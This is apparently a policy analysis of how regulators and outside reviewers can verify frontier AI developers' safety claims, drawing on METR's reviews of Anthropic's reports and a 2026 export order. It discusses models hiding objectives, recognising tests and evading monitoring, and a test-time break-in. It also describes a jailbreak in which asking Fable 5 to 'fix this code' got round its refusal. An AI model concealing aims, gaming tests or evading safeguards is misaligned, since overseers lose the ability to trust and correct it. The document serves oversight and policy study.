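Seth and Sankarapu, who work at Lexsi Labs, argued in May 2026 that governments are asking for a kind of proof that behavioural tests can't provide. They accept that these tests can show that a model has a capability, and can measure bias and reliability within stated limits. They object to using the tests to show that a model lacks something, such as hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

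They call a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. Their "audit gap" is the difference between the access that each law's evidence seems to require and the access that outside testers can routinely get. Of the seven laws and policies they examine most closely, California's SB 53 has the widest gap. Like an earlier bill, SB 1047, it addresses catastrophic risk, but it drops the requirement that a third party judge safety. Singapore's scheme does best, because it divides safety into narrower claims, and tests can settle many of them.

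The incidents of 2026 support part of this argument. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's, and AISI cannot tell how much of the newer models' good behaviour comes from their awareness of being tested.

But the argument is strongest for a model that conceals its objective perfectly, and real models may not. A regulator might start with a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective and assume that a model without one always passes the test. A pass then lowers the estimate only to 9.5% if a model with such an objective would pass 95% of the time, but to 0.6% if it would pass 5% of the time. The two tests may look the same to the regulator, so it needs evidence of how often each one catches a model with a hidden objective.

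Researchers can get some of that evidence by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking others to find it. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind contest of this kind, in which the teams with tools for examining the model's internals did considerably better than a team without access to its data. The result supports their case for wider access, and the method offers a way to measure a test's reliability rather than dismiss all tests. The measured detection rate may still be too high, because an objective that a model acquired by accident could be harder to find than a planted one.

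In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had no unknown tendencies that would increase alignment risk. It argued that its assessment would probably have detected a model with consistent hidden aims. In a critique of that argument, Redwood Research agreed with the conclusion, but largely because such aims had seemed unlikely before the assessment. It thought the evidence that the assessment would have caught them was weak, including the evidence that the model could not evade monitoring. A conclusion that depends mostly on how unlikely hidden aims seemed before testing becomes less reliable as models improve, even if they keep passing the same tests.

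Seth and Sankarapu want outside testers to be able to use probes and other internal evidence, and to compare a model before and after training. They concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. Probes also share some of the weakness of behavioural tests, because researchers have to train them on known examples of deception, and a new kind might look different inside the model.

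Their estimate of the audit gap is also open to dispute. It depends on their reading of what each law's evidence assumes, and they acknowledge that a company may satisfy the wording of a law with documents and its own statements. They used voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025 to judge what testers can get. In its October 2026 investigation, AISI had the full written reasoning of all eight models and could run them with their hacking filters off. This gave AISI more evidence than behaviour alone, but not access to the models' internals.

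A law can reduce the risk from misalignment without requiring proof that a model has no hidden objectives. A bank can open without proving that every cashier is honest, because it limits what each one can take and counts the money. A developer can likewise restrict a model's permissions, keep it off the internet and use something other than the model to monitor what it does. Outsiders can test these controls by trying to defeat them, although a sufficiently capable model might find a way around them that the testers missed.

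A regulator should not accept a developer's claim that a model has no hidden objectives without supporting evidence. It can ask how often the model took each harmful action in specific scenarios, how often the model suspected it was being tested, and how often the developer's methods for finding hidden objectives detected ones that researchers had planted. It should also ask which controls would still prevent serious harm if the developer is wrong about the model.

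## What independent reviewers can confirm, and on what terms

A regulator that cannot run such checks must rely on an outside reviewer who can. The value of the review depends on what the developer let the reviewer see and on who controlled the published text.

### Six kinds of access

A reviewer can have increasing levels of access to an AI developer, much like someone buying a house. The buyer can read the advertisement, which contains only what the seller chose to include. He learns more from the full survey, and more again if he can question the seller, run the taps and go through the repair bills. He would learn most by living there for a month.

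| Access | Claims about misuse it can test | Claims about misalignment it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Whether a claim about uplift rests on a comparison group | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence cited |
| Unredacted report | Whether the hidden passages change the account of who could get dangerous help | Whether the hidden passages weaken a reassuring conclusion |
| Written answers and interviews | Which users and routes the safeguards cover, as far as staff know | Which tests staff ran but left out, and whether they disagree about the results |
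| The model itself | Whether a determined user can get past the safeguards, and how much the model then helps | How often the model takes harmful actions in chosen scenarios, and what changes the rate |
| Raw logs | How many malicious users the developer missed, and when each filter was running | What models did in tests and ordinary work, including incidents nobody reported |
| Reviewers placed inside the company | Whether staff keep the safeguards running from month to month | Whether managers act on warnings, and how training changes between reports |

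This order is rough. The GAO had only customer accounts, yet it learned more about how well four chatbots' safeguards held up than it would have by interviewing the companies. A team working at the developer's offices that isn't allowed to read the logs may learn less about past incidents than a reviewer elsewhere who has them. The kinds of access also work best together, because a reviewer who finds something odd in the logs will want to ask someone about it and then try to reproduce it on the model.

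### METR's first three reviews

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The reviews are useful to compare because the reviewer and the developer stayed the same while the reviewer's access changed.

The earliest was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued in the report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR read drafts with and without redactions, then obtained more nonpublic evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic decided what to cut from the public version, and METR judged the cuts justified on balance.

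METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but disputed part of the argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that Anthropic had not specified which tasks it meant, and that the claim did not cover simple reasoning, such as noticing a test. Its main objection was that the model could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that would not be obvious from Anthropic's tests. METR thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities, a reason that becomes weaker as models become more capable.

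METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again had the unredacted text and other internal material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It mainly doubted whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, since the model might have recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

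METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. By then, an early version of the same model had carried out the January break-in, though nobody noticed until August. METR's statement was still accurate, because the break-in happened during a test, not public use. But a reviewer with an unredacted report and no logs could not have learned about the incident most relevant to its conclusion.

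The third review, in May, was the most critical. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based this argument partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the survey was small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

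METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. A regulator who recorded only that METR agreed would have missed the more useful finding that Anthropic had reached a probably correct answer by a poor argument. METR also warned that the argument overlooked a case in which AI greatly speeds up research before it can do all of it. Six months later, METR found something close to that at Anthropic.

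The summaries of these three reviews do not state whether Anthropic could have vetoed them. METR stated this at the top of the next two.

### The August 2026 ratings and the October review

Anthropic's August risk report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July 2026. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. It rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because most models now score near the maximum on its best tests, which can therefore no longer distinguish more capable models from less capable ones. Anthropic also retrospectively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering the gap in its filters.

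Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) noted that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. Anthropic reported that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

In October METR reviewed the misalignment section, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers wrote that they made minor changes after feedback from the company but changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz summarised the outcome by saying that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

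A review based only on the developer's report should have little effect on a regulator's estimate of the risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer's "low risk" conclusion is wrong. Because the developer selected all the evidence, the reviewer might agree 95% of the time if the conclusion is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. The reviewer's agreement then lowers the chance of error to 17%. If a reviewer with much more access would agree with a right conclusion just as often but with a wrong one only 30% of the time, its agreement would lower the chance to 7%.

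Anthropic's veto probably matters less to this calculation than the limited access. A developer would use a veto to block an unfavourable review, so a favourable one would have been published either way. As with selected test results, a veto does more damage if the regulator does not know how many reviews the developer commissioned. A reviewer may also soften criticism to avoid a veto.

### The high-access review of November

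METR's November review of the automated research section came out of a much deeper investigation. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on it at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what they received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, counts of code written, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

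The interviews still excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR also collected data for it, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. Their help was valuable because METR thought the two knew more about the subject than anyone else at the company, but it also meant METR relied on Anthropic's staff to find much of the evidence.

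Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, but METR could disclose that the company had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but it wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal (uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reposting of METR's text). Much of the hidden evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

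METR judged that risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but that the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. This does not contradict the October review, which covered a different section. It does show what access can add, since METR also found that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

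The difference between the public and private texts was small but important. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was true, but it would have misled readers about how close the company was to the threshold.

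The finding of low risk was also old by the time it appeared. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October. Regulators should not assume that METR's agreement about the July models applies to these later ones.

### What the 1.9-fold estimate measures

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR's main estimate is that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

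METR's overall judgement was more cautious than the statistics. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

Outsiders could easily have missed the change. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That is hard to argue once the unreleased models are included. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9.

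The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and thought that Anthropic's use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. But ruling out compute does not establish that AI use was responsible, and METR believed that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. METR also drew on interviews and informal staff polls. Employees using the best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Models improved only about twice as fast, so either the staff were overestimating or their output was not what limited progress. METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a similar survey, and in November it acknowledged that such reports are hard to interpret.

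Chan and Huamani list further caveats in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The acceleration might not extend beyond tasks that software can grade to messier work. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster. METR's team did not fully agree among themselves. However, they had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

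### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

*AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's policy as setting the threshold at "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' findings and concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed", though she did not present this as METR's official view. In its review, METR called this plausible for the July models. Anthropic's public position in August was that the threshold had not been crossed.

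The benchmark data cannot show whether progress has reached the threshold of 2, because 2 lies well inside the confidence interval for METR's estimate of 1.9. The threshold and the estimate may also measure different things. If only the speed-up caused by AI should count, 1.9 is too high. For example, if AI accounts for 60% of the additional progress, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.5 times the old one. But the threshold refers to progress before AI assistance, and Anthropic's engineers were probably getting some help from AI before October 2025. The true starting rate would then be lower than the one METR used, which would make 1.9 too low. The dates also differ, since METR's estimate describes October and the August report describes mid-July.

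On the day METR published, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy, ETV Bharat reported. Anthropic would then be judging whether it had crossed a threshold that it had set itself. It had updated that threshold between its February and August reports, according to the August report's list of policy changes.

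Changing a threshold can be reasonable if the old one measured the wrong thing. To judge whether the change was reasonable, a regulator should ask the developer to apply both versions to the same data and explain any difference in the results. It should ask for the private estimate as well as the public statement. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the full report without releasing it to competitors.

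### Four companies in one assessment

METR obtained different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of whether AI agents working inside a developer might act against that developer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March.

According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chain of thought, and review nonpublic evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve what nonpublic evidence METR published. The companies had no editorial control over the public report. METR stated that, except where noted, it had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

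These terms protected METR's conclusions better than the October veto did, and gave readers more of the evidence than they got in November. They may have been easier to agree on because the question was less commercially sensitive. A company can describe its monitoring without revealing how it trains models, but it can hardly explain why its research has sped up without showing competitors how to do the same.

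Having the companies take part together had another advantage. If three companies share a type of evidence and the fourth refuses, a regulator learns that sharing it is feasible and can ask the fourth why it refused. But the regulator can draw that inference only if it knows what each company supplied.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. He wrote that the team would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models.

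Negotiating the terms took longer. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them. On 15 October the company posted *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that a METR team had started to receive access.

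NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

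The team cannot see customer data, including conversations, which limits what it can check about misuse. For example, it cannot count the malicious users that Anthropic's monitors missed. Legal privilege could also be a problem after an incident, because a company's lawyers are likely to be involved in the internal inquiry.

METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has held talks with Hugging Face.

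The reviewer of the biological misuse argument therefore has weaker publication rights than the reviewer of the misalignment argument. There may be good reasons for this, since a careless sentence about weapons could do harm. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger rights after the current review. Until then, a regulator should ask to see SecureBio's findings directly and should not be reassured by the absence of a critical public review.

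By November Anthropic had delivered access and a set of publication rights. METR's two reports of 5 November do not show how well the arrangement works, because McCandlish described that project as separate from the embedded evaluators. A better test will be a report in which the embedded evaluators criticise something Anthropic would have preferred to keep quiet, such as an undisclosed incident.

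OpenAI has promised a similar scheme. A regulator can expect it to disclose the same details that Anthropic has: how many evaluators there are, which organisation they come from, what they cannot see, and whether the company can stop them from publishing. Both companies also pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators in the White House accord of September 2026, but the accord is voluntary.

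### The reviewers' own position

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. Critics think the comparison is too generous to the AI companies. In September Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was not independent enough, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its supervisor after a bad report. Under the terms it announced in October, Anthropic gave up the veto, which answers part of this criticism, but the terms do not oblige the company to continue the arrangement.

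Reviewers' dependence on developers for access is probably the most serious of these problems. A reviewer who publishes harsh findings may worry about getting less information next time, even if nobody has threatened that. METR published harsh findings in May and November, and Anthropic gave it more access after the first. That is encouraging, but the arrangement still depends on Anthropic continuing to tolerate such findings.

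Money is less of a concern. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But AI companies give it free use of their models, and KSL reports that METR uses this for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic's own criteria state that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. A regulator could ask what the free use is worth and whether METR could manage without it.

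METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under an accounting firm's standards, which would treat having lived with or dated the people under audit as a conflict. Mother Jones also notes that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. Auditors usually disclose such ties and keep the person off the relevant work, and METR could do the same.

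These ties could bias a reviewer in either direction. Friendship with a developer's staff may make a reviewer lenient, while belonging to a small community that fears AI catastrophe may make one too ready to find danger. In all five reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that risk was low. That would be suspicious if the risk had been high, but an honest reviewer would have reached the same conclusion if it was low. The five agreements are not independent of each other, since they came from one organisation working largely from one company's material. A second reviewer with different staff and a different outlook would add more than a sixth review by METR.

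The reviews are careful, so it is easy to overlook how narrow their scope is. METR's five reviews covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research, but none assessed Anthropic's case on biological weapons. The first two covered whole reports, which dealt only with sabotage. Each of the later three examined a single section of a broader risk report, which makes it harder to notice when a weakness in one section undermines another.

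Developers also have good reason to worry about reviewers' security. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A reviewer that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, so a regulator that demands deep access should also ask how the reviewer protects what it learns.

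In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant. They could also tell which investigators were good, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with choosing a friendly one. METR says its November report did not meet this standard.

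### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a common scale for how much confidence an audit justifies. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper treats AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2, which requires deeper access and less reliance on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor must also be able to rule out serious deception.

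METR's October 2026 review covered only one section of one report, so it would reach the first level at best. The November investigation went much deeper, but it addressed a single subject and relied on data that Anthropic's staff had gathered. Nothing suggests that Anthropic deceived METR, but METR might not have found out if Anthropic had withheld inconvenient results. The embedded team could do better if it can search internal systems itself instead of asking for documents.

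An assurance level describes how thoroughly an auditor checked, and a very thorough audit can find that a company's safeguards are poor. A regulator should therefore record the level and the finding separately. Assurance levels would also help prevent a common exaggeration, in which a developer calls a model "independently reviewed" when the reviewer only read the developer's report.

### Questions to ask of any review

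1. Who chose the scope, and which of the developer's claims did it leave out?
2. What kinds of access did the reviewer have, and what did it request but not receive?
3. Who selected the data, and could the reviewer check them against the original records?
4. Could the developer veto, delay or redact the review, and did it do so?
5. Which conclusions depend on redacted evidence, and can the regulator see that evidence in confidence?
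6. Does the reviewer accept the developer's argument, or only its conclusion?
7. What date do the findings describe, and which models has the developer trained since?
8. What does the reviewer receive from the developer, including free use of its models, and which of its staff have personal ties there?
9. How many other reviews did the developer commission, and what happened to them?
10. What finding would have led the reviewer to disagree, and would it have been free to publish that?

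## Deciding when a claim cannot be checked

Sometimes a regulator has to act before a reviewer can check a developer's claim, or after the developer has refused to allow a review. Waiting for better evidence is also a decision, because the model usually stays in use in the meantime. What the regulator should do depends partly on why nobody outside the company can check the claim.

### Three kinds of unverifiable claim

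Some claims go unchecked because the developer withholds evidence it could safely release. In August 2026 Anthropic did not give Congress the logs of its break-ins, but about two weeks later it published one of the transcripts in full, so danger to the public was probably not why it had withheld that one. A developer may have understandable motives, such as protecting trade secrets, but trade secrets don't justify withholding evidence from a regulator that can keep them confidential. Such a regulator should demand the evidence and draw conclusions from a refusal.

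Other evidence would be dangerous to publish. For example, a transcript in which a model corrects someone's method for making a toxin would also help others make it. The regulator should infer nothing from a developer's decision to keep such a transcript private. But the danger comes from wide publication, so a few officials with the right expertise can still read it in confidence.

Nobody yet knows how to test some claims, such as that a model has no hidden objectives. If the regulator treated the lack of proof as proof of guilt, it would punish honest and dishonest developers alike. Instead, it has to act on its best estimate of whether the claim is true, and fund research into better tests.

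Developers have a reason to blur these distinctions, since "publication would be dangerous" and "the science is unsettled" both sound better than "we would rather not share the evidence". The regulator can find out which explanation is true by offering to inspect the evidence in confidence, an offer that a developer worried only about publication should accept.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

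Suppose a regulator is considering a containment rule after an incident. The rule costs 10, in whatever unit the regulator uses for both costs and harms. If the model's behaviour is a real cause of such incidents, the expected loss over the next year is 100, and the rule would halve it. If the model's behaviour is not a cause, the rule achieves nothing. (These numbers are invented too.)

The rule saves 50 if the model is at fault and costs 10 either way, so it is worth imposing when the probability of fault is above 10/50, or 20%.

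In the earlier example, the regulator still put that probability at 39% after the developer blamed operations alone. At 39%, the rule saves 19.5 on average, for a net gain of 9.5. The regulator should therefore impose the rule, even though it thinks the developer's denial is probably true.

If the regulator could learn the truth immediately, it would impose the rule only when the model was at fault, gaining 40 in those cases and nothing in the others, for an average of 15.6. Settling the question first is therefore worth about 6 (15.6 minus 9.5). An investigation that can be wrong is worth less. If reruns indicated a fault in 90% of cases where the model was at fault and 20% of cases where it was not, their result would be worth about 3.3.

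The 39% doesn't need to be exact. Under other plausible assumptions about how often the developer denies fault, the earlier estimates ran from 24% to 49%, all high enough to justify the rule. The regulator's starting estimate matters more. An official whose estimate fell from 20% to 14% after the denial would not impose the rule, although settling the question would still be worth 5.6 to her.

### Delay, irreversible harm and rules that are hard to lift

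Investigations take time. The next table gives the average net gain from each course of action at a probability of 39%. It assumes that the harm and the rule's cost both build up evenly over the year, and that the investigation is free and always reaches the right answer.

| What the regulator does | Three-month investigation | Six-month investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Imposes the rule for the year and never investigates | 9.5 | 9.5 |
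| Waits for the result, then decides | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| Imposes the rule now and lifts it if the result clears the model | 14.1 | 12.6 |

Acting immediately while investigating does best in both columns. Waiting is a reasonable second choice if the answer will come soon, but the worst choice if the investigation takes six months.

These results change if the rule is hard to lift. Imposing a rule immediately is worth only 9.5 if it will stay in force for the year whatever the investigation finds. Waiting for a three-month investigation is worth 11.7, so the regulator should wait. It should act immediately only if there is at least a roughly even chance that it would lift the rule after an investigation cleared the model. Officials are less likely to lift a rule than they tend to expect, because they could be blamed for the next accident.

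Irreversible harm, by contrast, strengthens the case for imposing the rule now. If the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 100, because nobody could repair the damage, the rule is worth imposing at any probability above 2%. At 39%, even a rule that nobody will ever lift is worth 185, compared with about 143 for waiting three months, because the harm that could happen during the wait matters far more than the burden of an unnecessary rule.

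If a regulator acts on many cases that only just pass a 2% threshold, about 49 in every 50 of its rules will restrict a model that was not at fault. A regulator could also justify almost any rule by assuming a large enough loss. It should therefore explain how the model could cause the catastrophe and how the rule would prevent it, and let others dispute both explanations.

A higher cost raises the threshold. If the rule also took a useful tool away from hospitals or security teams, raising its cost from 10 to 30, the regulator would need a probability above 60%, so 39% would no longer be enough.

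### Options short of a permanent ban

Live monitoring and narrower permissions are among the easiest measures to justify because they help whether the cause is misuse or misalignment. If monitoring is expected to prevent losses from malicious customers alone that exceed its cost, the regulator can require it without settling whether the model is at fault. Preserving logs costs even less, and the regulator should order it on the first day because the developer may otherwise delete them routinely.

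A temporary order suits a serious danger that an investigation could confirm or rule out within months. The order should state what the regulator fears, what evidence would change its mind, and when the order will lapse unless the regulator renews it with reasons. An expiry date protects the developer from an order that stays in force because officials have lost interest in the case. But it gives the developer a reason to stall, so the countdown to expiry should pause while the developer withholds evidence the regulator has requested.

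Confidential inspection lets the regulator see secret or dangerous evidence without publishing it. As with outside reviews, its value depends on how much the inspectors can see and rerun. The regulator should publish what the inspectors checked and concluded.

If the developer refuses inspection, the regulator can presume that the missing logs would have counted against the developer. US federal courts can make a similar presumption when a party loses electronic records, but only if that party intended to keep them from its opponent. For AI incidents, the presumption should depend on whether the developer had an innocent reason to refuse.

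Suppose a developer would withhold its logs from the public 80% of the time if they implicated its model, and 40% of the time if they did not, to protect trade secrets. Withholding them then raises the regulator's estimate that the logs implicate the model from 39% to 56%. If the regulator offers confidential inspection, a developer with harmless logs might refuse only 10% of the time. If a developer with damaging logs would still refuse 80% of the time, a refusal raises the estimate from 39% to 84%. Offering inspection first therefore makes the presumption fairer and more informative.

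The developer should be able to rebut the presumption, and the regulator should apply it only where the logs would help answer the question. The regulator should not presume that a model has hidden objectives just because the developer cannot produce a log showing that it has none.

### Objections to acting without proof

Developers may disclose less if regulators treat candour harshly. In the earlier example, a developer's admission raised the regulator's estimate to 89%. If admissions lead to restrictions and fines, developers will learn to deny fault.

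A low threshold for precautions partly answers this objection. Since the containment rule applies at 39% as well as at 89%, a developer gains nothing by denying fault. Regulators can also reduce or waive the fine for a candid developer while keeping the containment, since its model may still be dangerous. Candour also shortens the investigation, so a blameless developer spends less time under the rule. None of this helps if the developer never reports the incident.

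Another objection is that officials who can act on weak evidence can use that power against companies they dislike. Written reasons, expiry dates and a quick appeal would make such abuse harder, though a hostile official could still do a lot of damage before an appeal succeeded.

Writing down the probabilities behind a decision lets others see which guess determined the outcome. Some will object that invented numbers make a guess look scientific, but the regulator has to guess whether or not it writes them down. Still, if reasonable changes to the numbers would reverse the decision, the regulator should say so and choose the action that is easiest to undo.

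### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government restricted an AI model on disputed evidence in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong filters against hacking. It released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, wherever they lived. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not verify its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier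 model.

#### Who supplied the evidence

The best-documented evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. Anthropic gave their paper to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

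Moussouris thought this was ordinary defensive work, but Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that an attacker could use the same request to find flaws, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Anthropic later disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which sounds more serious than Moussouris's summary suggested.

Amazon told Anthropic first, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose by raising the alarm, so its warning is more credible than a competitor's would have been. But Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models,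 which supports rules for every developer much more strongly than an order against one.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials. Nobody has named them or explained whether they had tested Fable 5 themselves, had only heard about Amazon's results, or competed with Anthropic, so their calls add little evidence.

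The government published almost no evidence of its own. Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story reposted by News Times (2026). He did warn that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain what those users could do with the models. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

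Officials may also have had reasons that had little to do with Amazon's finding. They had learned that Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. According to TechSpot, Senator Mark Warner on 11 June relayed a claim by the NSA's head that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. This claim is second-hand, but it concerns the underlying model's abilities, so the dispute about Amazon's prompts does not affect it.

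#### What anyone checked

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. This comparison is the right way to measure the jailbreak's uplift, but Anthropic ran it, and outsiders could not repeat it exactly without Amazon's paper.

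About 100 security professionals signed an open letter urging the government to lift the controls. Their experience gives weight to their view that other models can also find flaws in code, but much less to their judgement of Amazon's finding, since Moussouris wrote that her co-signatories had not yet read the paper. She had read it, but she does not mention rerunning the tests, and Anthropic had chosen her as its reviewer. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics do not affect whether Haiku can reproduce an exploit, and officials could have asked an expert they trusted to check.

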